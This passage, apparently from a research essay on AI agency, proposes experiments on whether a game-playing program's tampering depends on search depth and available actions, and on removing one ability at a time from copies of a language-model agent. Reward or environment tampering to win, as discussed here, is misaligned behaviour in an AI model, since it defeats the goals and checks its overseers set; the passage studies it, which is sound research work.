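If the program tampers in 60% of games with 800 simulations and 5% with one, search raises the tampering rate by 55 percentage points. If the rates are 60% and 58%, the policy has already learned to tamper and search adds almost nothing. The researchers would also have to vary the amount of search in training, because a policy learns from the results of earlier searches.

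Together, the two experiments could distinguish between the main explanations. If the program tampers as soon as the actions are available, however much it searches, the closed world was the main thing preventing tampering. If it tampers only when it has both a wide range of actions and extensive search, planning contributes to tampering in a way that a closed world hides. If tampering stays rare even after the program has learned what the actions do and that they would help it win, tampering probably requires a separate mechanism.

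Researchers could also work in the opposite direction, starting with a language-model agent that has some of every dimension of agency and removing one ability at a time. This would resemble the study of brain damage, except that neuropsychologists have to assume their patients' minds had the same structure before the damage, while copies of one model are identical. Researchers could limit the reasoning of one copy and take away the tools of another. If the copy with limited reasoning no longer started even easy tasks on its own, that would be evidence that planning and autonomy depend on each other in that system.
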